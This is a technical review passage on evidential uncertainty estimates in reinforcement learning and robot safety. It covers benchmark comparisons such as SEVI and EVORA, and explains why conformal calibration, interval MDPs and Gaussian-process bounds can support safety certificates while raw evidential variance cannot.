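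Rajakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten runs per game. They compared their agent with others, including CEQR-DQN, an evidential agent with the same network and an ordinary buffer, and UADQN, which estimates uncertainty without evidential learning. They tried two settings for how often to update the threshold. With the better setting for each game, their agent averaged 258 on Space Invaders, compared with 222 for CEQR-DQN, and 28 on Seaquest, compared with 20. On Asterix it averaged 35.2, compared with 34.2, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. UADQN outperformed their agent on Freeway, 56.7 to 51.1, and on two small control tasks.

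The comparison with CEQR-DQN shows the effect of storing steps twice, but not whether the uncertainty estimate contributed to it. Only rewarded steps can be stored twice, so the gain could come from replaying rewards more often. A comparison with an agent that duplicates the same number of rewarded steps at random would test this. The experiments on the small tasks included a buffer that favors steps with large prediction errors. On CartPole, this buffer averaged 19, the ordinary buffer 261, and the uncertainty-driven buffer 294. Most of the gap between the first and the last is therefore due to how badly the error-based buffer worked.

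*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same kind of evidential regression to agents in environments whose dynamics change over time. A poor ranking mainly wastes training time in a simulated game, but it can damage the hardware of a physical robot.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds a safety layer to robots that learn by trial and error. Its main part is a critic, a network that predicts the risk of a future safety violation if the robot takes a proposed action. The critic uses Amini and colleagues' loss on the log-odds of that risk, so it also outputs an epistemic variance. If either the risk or the variance exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy trained beforehand on recordings of people steering the robot away from near-failures chooses the action instead.

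They chose the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. For plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for the risk and 0.45 for the variance. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task. If every variance had been ten times larger, the same procedure would have set the variance threshold at 4.5, and the handovers would have been the same.

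The tests covered two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and one real task, USB insertion with a Franka arm. The table shows average unsafe events per training run. The simulated tasks had five runs per method, and the USB task had three sessions of three hours each. SERL has no safety layer, SAC-C penalizes violations during learning, and SQRL uses an ordinary risk critic to hand over to the same recovery policy.

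| Method | Unsafe events, blocks | Unsafe events, nut | Unsafe events, USB | Final success, USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| SAC-C | 281 | 410 | 37 | 70% |
| SQRL | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

With the risk threshold alone, the evidential critic did about as well as the ordinary one, so the improvement came from adding the variance threshold. Across the three tasks, using both thresholds led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using the variance threshold alone and 24% fewer than using the risk threshold alone.

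Part of this gain may come from the full system intervening more often. For a given set of proposed actions, a second trigger can add handovers but not remove any. A fairer test would lower the risk threshold of the risk-only version until it intervened as often as the full system.

Shithil and Liu also compared how well the critic and an ensemble of five predicted failures, but they did not test the ensemble as the controller of handovers. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the USB port, the evidential critic's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs classified correctly) was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the ensemble. The ensemble took 8.2 milliseconds per decision and the evidential critic 2.6, but both were fast enough for an arm that acts ten times a second. Testing handovers controlled by the ensemble would have shown whether the reduction in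 unsafe events requires an evidential estimate or whether any reasonable estimate of epistemic uncertainty would do.

They also trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 failures from one narrow spot where the arm tends to get stuck. The epistemic variance on 50 further failures from the same spot fell as the training data grew. Shen and colleagues had found almost no such fall in evidential classifiers. But in evidential regression, epistemic variance can make up nearly all of the total variance, which shrinks when a critic predicts better after training on more failures. The epistemic variance can therefore fall even if it doesn't measure the amount of data. A faithful epistemic variance would have to fall by a factor of about ten between 20 and 200 independent failures.

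### Driving on unfamiliar ground

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) uses both a ranking and a magnitude to drive robots off-road. Its network predicts the traction of each patch of ground from the patch's height and type, where traction is the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. The design resembles a Natural Posterior Network, with ranges of traction as the classes and a density model for the evidence.

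The planner simulates about a thousand candidate paths and assumes poor traction on all of them. For each patch, it uses the average over the worst part of the predicted traction distribution, called the conditional value at risk. Suppose a bush gives a traction of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3. The mean is 0.66, but the average over the worst 40% of cases is 0.3, so a command of 3 meters per second moves the simulated robot at 0.9 meters per second instead of about 2. This calculation needs accurate probabilities, but they mostly describe aleatoric uncertainty. The network can learn this uncertainty because the robot measures traction repeatedly and each patch's training target is a histogram of the measurements.

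For epistemic uncertainty, the planner only needs the densities to rank patches of ground by familiarity, because it penalizes crossing any patch whose density falls below a threshold set from the training data. In the outdoor tests, the threshold was the lowest density in the training data, so the penalty applied only to ground less familiar than anything the robot had trained on.

Low evidence still pulls the predicted traction towards a flat distribution. With 20 traction ranges, the flat distribution makes up half of the prediction when the total evidence is 20, but only 1% when it is 2,000. The scale of the evidence depends on a constant that Cai and colleagues set for numerical reasons, so changing the constant could change the predicted traction of the same ground.

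In a simulation based on two real forests, one for training and one for testing, avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30% but made journeys longer. The experimenters chose two routes for their difficulty and made ten attempts at each for every threshold. They then trained the network on five minutes of walking by Spot, a four-legged robot, and sent the robot through taller vegetation than it had trained on. Without the penalty for unfamiliar ground, the robot got stuck and needed human help, but with the penalty it completed six trips unaided.

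An ablation suggests that the evidential part of the loss contributed little to detecting unfamiliar ground. When Cai and colleagues replaced their loss with a version that ignores the amount of evidence, the AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.802, with standard deviations between runs of 0.07 and 0.04. Training the density model separately from the rest of the network made a larger difference, lowering the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.665. *PIETRA* (2024), a later system from the same project, describes the densities as proxies for epistemic uncertainty and relies on a hand-designed physical model where the ground is unfamiliar.

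### Discounting imagined futures

A world model is a learned dynamics model that an agent uses to imagine the results of its actions. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an evidential output to four existing world models. This output gives a vacuity, called doubt, for each imagined step. The trust in a step is 1 minus its doubt, rescaled so that the lowest allowed doubt, 0.01, gives a trust of 1. The agent multiplies the trust values along an imagined sequence and uses the product to weight later rewards.

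Here the size of the doubt matters, not only how it ranks the steps. If the doubt is 0.10 at each of 15 steps, the trust at the end is 0.24. If it is 0.05, the trust is 0.54. Halving every doubt leaves the ranking unchanged but more than doubles the weight of the most distant rewards, which can change the action the agent chooses.

Wen et al. acknowledge the results of Bengs et al. and Jürgens et al., and agree that fitting the observed transitions can't determine the total evidence. They add a KL penalty towards zero evidence and argue that the estimated uncertainty then tracks how often the agent has tried an action in a given state. In this argument, they count the penalty once for each state-action pair and the fit once for each observed transition. But the training loss in their paper includes the penalty for every transition, so the balance between the two doesn't shift as data accumulate.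 State-action pairs the agent has never tried add nothing to the loss.

The argument also assumes that the training target already reflects the count. Even then, the doubt can be much too large, though this at least errs on the side of caution. With a small penalty, their formula gives a doubt equal to the number of classes times the smallest class probability in the target. For a coin, this is 0.33 after 9 heads in 10 tosses and 0.20 after 9,000 in 10,000, whereas counting the tosses gives 0.17 and 0.0002. The excess disappears if some outcome never occurs, which is common when a variable has 32 classes, as in most of these models.

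The doubt score worked well as a detector. In one test, the experimenters opened a sealed door in a maze and checked whether each score was higher in the new room, whose walls looked familiar. With DreamerV3, a widely used world model, the AUROC was 0.77 for the doubt score, 0.48 for a separate evidential output trained on the finished model, 0.31 for the entropy of the predictions and 0.21 for an ensemble of three. The ensemble's members therefore agreed more in the new room than in the rest of the maze.

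They used this ranking to stop an agent from exploring a dead end whose walls they had repainted after training. The agent turned around when its uncertainty on three consecutive images exceeded the 99th percentile for familiar images. It reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 when it ignored its uncertainty. These step counts come from a single pair of runs, but across two altered mazes, 143 of the 145 alarms occurred in rooms that had changed.

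The multiplied trust had a smaller effect. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent simulated eight futures at every step and took the first action of the best one. Weighting the rewards by trust changed its choice 43% of the time. Over 50 runs, the agent died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps, about 7% less than the 4.08 for an agent with the same world model but no trust weights. Since trust always lowers the weight of distant rewards, a stronger fixed discount on every simulated step might also have reduced deaths, and so might a discount based on ensemble disagreement.

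Good performance also doesn't show that the estimated uncertainty is the right size. When Wen and colleagues varied the penalty weight by a factor of 33 on a simulated walking task, the agent's score stayed between 924 and 949.

### Safety margins and what trials can show

Some planners have to satisfy a chance constraint, such as a collision probability below 5%. One method is constraint tightening, or planning as if obstacles were larger than they are. The extra margin has to cover the gap between the planned path and the real one. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) take the margin from a conformal bound on that gap, not from an evidential output. If the real path stays within 0.3 meters of the planned one with 95% probability, a plan that keeps 0.3 meters clear of every obstacle avoids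 collisions with at least 95% probability. A margin ten times too small would remove this guarantee. The same error in SEVI's variance would have made no difference, because its designers would have set the threshold to match.

The robot trials suggest that evidential estimates can be useful, but they don't rule out high failure rates. The USB arm still averaged 15 unsafe events per session, or one every 12 minutes. With unfamiliar objects and cables around the port, its critic missed 43% of unsafe runs. Spot made six trips without help, but even if the trips were independent, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only that it needs help on more than 39% of trips. More such trips would lower that figure for the same route, but they would not bound errors on ground the robot never reached.

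The states a robot reaches also change as it learns. Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds before online training, during which the arm's policy kept changing. The recovery policy adds another risk. The variance threshold triggers it in states unlike the critic's training data, and its own demonstrations may not cover those states either. Shithil and Liu state that the system gives no formal guarantee against violations.

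## What a safety certificate for learned dynamics requires

A certificate can cover states the robot never reached in trials only if its designer knows how wrong the model might be there. The usual premise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within a stated distance of the prediction at every state and action the proof covers. The proof can then conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot respects its limits at every time step. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) call such a robot δ-safe in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*.

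A separate 99% interval for each state is a much weaker premise. If the intervals along a 50-step path failed independently, all 50 would hold only 61% of the time. A planner can lower that rate further, because it searches for actions that look good under the model, and some look good only because the model is wrong about them.

A safety certificate also needs a limit on random disturbances. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) assume that the noise never exceeds a known size, and they bound the error in the learned dynamics separately.

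### How small errors add up

After one step, the prediction is off by at most the one-step error ε. At the second step, the model starts from a slightly wrong state, and the dynamics may stretch this gap before the model adds a new error. The Lipschitz constant L limits the stretching: under the same controller, two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L × d apart. The largest possible error after t steps is therefore

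ε × (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(t−1)).

With L = 1.05, the bound grows like this:

| Steps | One-step error 0.01 | One-step error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| 36 | 0.96 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 9.7 | 0.97 |

Suppose a planned path stays a distance of 1 from the nearest obstacle. If the one-step error can be as large as 0.01, the bound certifies 36 steps. A designer who wrongly believes the limit is 0.001 would certify all 50 steps, with what looks like a large margin. The robot might still arrive safely, because the error of 2.1 after 50 steps is a worst case, but the certificate would not guarantee it.

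Evidential regression can produce an error of this size. In the earlier example with a total variance of 18, fits with epistemic standard deviations of 4.0 (ν = 0.1) and 0.40 (ν = 109) are equally good.

### Evidential variance on its own

A designer could avoid this ambiguity by using the interval for the outcome itself, which doesn't depend on how ν splits the variance. In the same example, the 95% interval is the prediction ± 8.3 for every ν. But no theorem guarantees that such intervals contain the outcome at the stated rate, as *ConfEviSurrogate* acknowledges. In its tests on new simulations, the coverage of the raw intervals differed notably from the target at lower confidence levels. Calibration brought the coverage closer to the target and narrowed the intervals.

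Multiplying a predicted standard deviation by a safety factor doesn't give a proven error bound. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) proves a worst-case error bound for learned forces on a pendulum and a landing drone, using a model that isn't evidential. However, its algorithm replaces the bound with β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the path. This is justified if the true function comes from the distribution that the model predicts and β is large enough. The paper sets β to 0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone, although a Gaussian error lies within half a standard deviation only 38% of the time and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. Both simulated systems stayed safe, but the proof doesn't cover the algorithm that controlled them.

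### Scaling a conformal interval

Conformal prediction provides a coverage theorem for any model, including an evidential one, by measuring its errors on new runs. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes a scaled version, which divides each error by a local estimate of spread. The evidential standard deviation can serve as that estimate:

1. Train the network and fix the controller.
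2. Run the controller from 99 new starting points, drawn from the same source as future ones.
3. For each run, divide the prediction error at every step by the evidential standard deviation at that step, and record the largest ratio.
4. Let q be the largest of the 99 recorded ratios.
5. For a new run, draw a tube around the predicted path. Its radius at each step is q times the evidential standard deviation.

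The new run's ratio is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it exceeds q with probability at most 1/100. The true path therefore stays inside the tube at every step with probability at least 99%.

For n calibration runs and an error rate α, q is the k-th smallest ratio, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 98 runs and α = 0.01, k is 99, but there are only 98 ratios. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by adding an infinite value to the list, which makes the tube infinitely wide. A finite tube therefore needs at least 99 calibration runs for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

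This procedure corrects a uniform error of scale. If every standard deviation is ten times too small, every ratio is ten times too large, and the tube stays the same. The evidential output affects only where the tube is wide or narrow. With a good ranking, the tube is narrow where the model is accurate. A bad ranking makes the tube wider than necessary but doesn't reduce the guaranteed coverage. The procedure also needs no Lipschitz constant, because the recorded errors already include any compounding.

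*ConfEviSurrogate* instead moves each end of the evidential interval according to how far calibration outcomes fell beyond it. As printed, the procedure allows each end to fail at a rate of α, so the two together can fail at a rate of 2α. This guarantees coverage of 1 − 2α rather than the 1 − α stated in the theorem. Using α/2 at each end would fix this.

*ConfEviSurrogate* also calibrates each point of a simulated volume separately. Its cosmology volumes have 16.8 million points, so with 90% coverage at each point, about 1.7 million points per volume would fall outside their intervals on average. A robot's certificate must cover every step of a run at once, so the procedure above records the largest ratio in each run.

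### Limits of the conformal guarantee

The 99% is an average over runs. Suppose one run in 200 crosses ice, where the evidential standard deviation is far too small. The tube could miss every one of these runs and still contain 99.5% of all paths. About 61% of calibration sets of 99 runs would include no icy run. A coverage guarantee at each individual input would solve this, but *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that such a guarantee is generally impossible.

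The 99% is also an average over calibration sets. If the 99 runs go unusually well, the tube will be too narrow. About one set in 20 gives a tube that contains less than 97% of future paths. A designer who wants to be 99% confident that the tube will contain at least 99% of future paths needs 459 calibration runs, again using the largest ratio.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) turn conformal tubes into a safety certificate. They calibrate the tubes on 1,000 trajectories, predict paths from 2,000 other random starts, and count the starts whose tubes avoid all unsafe states. On CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, they certified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the rival controllers had a useful certificate beyond 20. With their settings, the certified probability can't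 exceed 83% even if every tube avoids the unsafe states, because the tubes have only 90% coverage and the proof also allows for sampling error.

Their theorem assumes that the coverage holds at every fixed start, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Average coverage supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A run can be unsafe only if its tube touches an unsafe state or its path leaves the tube, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that the tube touches no unsafe state, minus 10 percentage points.

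Changing the controller is a more serious problem because the conformal argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run would be equally likely in any order. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that when a car drives among pedestrians, every policy update violates this requirement. If pedestrians behave predictably around a slow car, the tube is narrow and the planner may speed up, which changes how the pedestrians behave. A learned dynamics model has the same problem even without pedestrians, because a new policy takes the robot to different states, where the model's errors may be larger.

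Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues widen the tube by the largest effect the change in actions could have. If the new actions could move the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 meters, the radius grows by 0.3 meters before the car uses the new policy. Calculating this effect requires known Lipschitz constants, so the certificate again depends on an assumption about the real system. A change in the environment can break exchangeability even if the policy stays the same, so *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns against simply reusing calibration data from the training conditions.

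### Credal sets and interval Markov decision processes

Credal sets suit a different kind of proof, which uses interval Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and a probability for each transition. The interval version gives each transition a range of probabilities, so every state-action pair has a credal set of next-state distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the analysis as a game against an adversary, called nature, that picks the worst distribution in each set.

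Let V(s) be the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal safely from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in unsafe states. For the other states, a program starts from 0 and repeats this calculation once for each step the proof covers:

V(s) = max over actions of [min over allowed distributions p of Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

Suppose an action leads to a good state with V = 1, a poor state with V = 0.5, or a crash with V = 0. The probability of the good state is between 0.80 and 0.95, that of the poor state is between 0.04 and 0.15, and that of the crash is between 0.01 and 0.08. The adversary starts from the three lower limits, which add up to 0.85, and assigns the remaining 0.15 to the worst outcomes first. The crash gets its maximum of 0.08, the poor state gets 0.12 and the good state stays at 0.80. The guaranteed value is 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.86. With best guesses of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the expected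 value is 0.935. A planner that used these best guesses would choose this action over another with a guaranteed value of 0.90, while a planner that assumed the worst case would choose the other.

This calculation gives a certificate if every interval contains the true probability. The union bound makes it possible to guarantee them all together, because the chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, each with two possible outcomes, so that one interval per pair is enough. For 99% confidence in all of them, each interval can have a failure probability of at most δ = 0.00001. After N independent samples of a pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a half-width of

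√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With 1,000 samples per pair, the half-width is 0.078. A single 99% interval would have a half-width of 0.051, so covering a thousand pairs together makes each interval only about 50% wider. The larger burden is collecting a million samples in total.

The designer has to divide the error rate among the intervals, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) does. The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) divides the half-width instead. In this example, that would give intervals of about ±0.00005, which would usually miss the true probability.

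Even valid intervals can be too wide for a long task. In the next table, a robot takes 50 steps, the designer has seen no crashes in N samples of each pair, and δ is still 0.00001. The table compares Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's.

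| Samples per pair | Upper crash probability, Hoeffding | Guaranteed safety, 50 steps | Upper crash probability, Clopper–Pearson | Guaranteed safety, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 2% | 0.012 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 29% | 0.0012 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.0078 | 68% | 0.00012 | 99.4% |

Other approximations can give even narrower intervals, but they lose the guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects the popular Wilson interval because it can contain the true probability less often than stated, especially when that probability is near 0 or 1. This matters for crash probabilities, which are usually near 0.

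An ensemble or a credal network needs much less sampling, because it can produce an interval for a pair that nobody has sampled. Suppose five networks predict crash probabilities between 0.001 and 0.003. The worst-case calculation can use that interval, but no theorem limits the chance that the true probability is 0.02, so the union bound has no failure probability to include. This concern is realistic, since Löhr and colleagues found that ensemble hulls had low coverage on human labels. For large networks, relative-likelihood and conformalized sets don't provide a failure probability for each interval either.

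Robots also have continuous states, so a designer must divide the states into regions and find probability intervals that are valid for every point in each region. Badings, Romao and colleagues do this in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) for a simulated drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. For each of 20,000 noise samples, they compute a box containing every next state that could follow from any point in the region with any allowed mass. Boxes that lie entirely inside a target region count towards the lower bound on the transition probability, and boxes that touch it count towards the upper bound. The bounds also allow for sampling error.

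When the true mass was at the edge of its range, a controller designed for exactly 1 kg fell short of its certified success probability from 6% of starting states, while a controller that allowed for the whole range never fell short. However, the range was given in advance. If a credal network had supplied it, the certificate would also need a proof that the range contained the true mass.

The adversary can treat the drone as light in one region and heavy in the next, although a real drone has only one mass. In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues call this independence between states or actions rectangularity. Because of this freedom, the guaranteed probability may be lower than necessary, though it is still valid.

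### A bound with stated assumptions

Gaussian processes can supply the premise for continuous states directly. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, with a kernel that specifies how closely the values at any two inputs are related. Updating it on data gives a mean and a standard deviation σ at every input. Koller and colleagues use a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the mean is at most βσ at all states and actions at once. Here

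β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where λ is the noise level and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's complexity, as measured by the kernel, and the designer has to know it in advance. With B = 2, λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 3.6. If the true complexity were 20, β would have to be 21.6, so choosing B = 2 would understate the error bound sixfold.

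Data alone can't confirm the value of B, so this certificate can fail too. But the assumption is explicit, and an engineer can challenge it or choose a larger value. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) also need limits of this kind for their method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, and they note that setting them too high keeps learning safe but can slow it down. Evidential regression has no comparable known condition on the true dynamics that guarantees its variance bounds the error. Prajapat and colleagues say their approach would also work with other probabilistic models that have a similar error bound and meet a condition for finishing in finite time. An evidential network could provide the safety premise if someone proved such a bound for it.

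### Monitoring and data collection beside a proof

Evidential estimates can still help in a certified system if the proof doesn't depend on them. If a proof shows that a backup controller can take over safely at any point during normal operation, a monitor can hand control to the backup whenever the evidential variance is high. False alarms waste time, and a missed alarm leaves the robot with the protection it already had. Koller and colleagues' system has a suitable backup, because the planner always keeps a path back to a safe region where a known controller can keep the system. Shithil and Liu's recovery policy had no such proof. If the certificate uses conformal calibration, the monitor must also be active during the calibration runs, because its handovers are part of the policy.

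*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a stricter run-time check, called a shield, that uses learned probability intervals to restrict the agent's actions. The safety argument depends on these intervals, so they need guaranteed coverage, and an evidential estimate can't replace them.

A monitor can also be used to detect conditions outside the proof's assumptions. A certificate for dry floors doesn't cover wet ones, and evidential variance may rise when the robot's camera shows an unfamiliar surface. But the variance depends only on the network's inputs. If these are joint angles and motor commands, a heavier load at a familiar position produces the same inputs and so the same variance. Comparing predicted states with measured ones could reveal the load after a few steps. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives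 the policy a conformal error threshold that rises as conditions change, so the policy can adjust its actions.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues choose the next experiment where their model is most uncertain, but only among controls that a lower confidence bound shows to be safe enough. They use the same kernel-based standard deviation to choose the experiment and to compute the bound. An evidential score could instead be used to choose the experiment, with the kernel-based bound still restricting which experiments are allowed. A poor score would then waste experiments without making them less safe.

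*ConfEviSurrogate* provides some evidence that evidential scores could guide this choice. It measures the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and actual error across the points of each simulated volume:

| Method | Ocean | Cosmology | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Dropout | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the competing methods used a different training loss and were much less accurate on the ocean and cosmology data. Like AUROC, the correlations don't depend on the overall scale of the uncertainties, so they support using the scores to choose new simulations but not to bound errors.

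Ma and colleagues already use a neural network's predictions of the error tube's width only in training, to help produce a policy whose tubes avoid unsafe states. For the certificate, they calculate the widths from calibration trajectories. An evidential network could replace the width predictor. If its estimates were ten times too small, the trained policy might pass too close to obstacles, but the calibrated tubes would then touch the obstacles and the certified probability of safety would fall.
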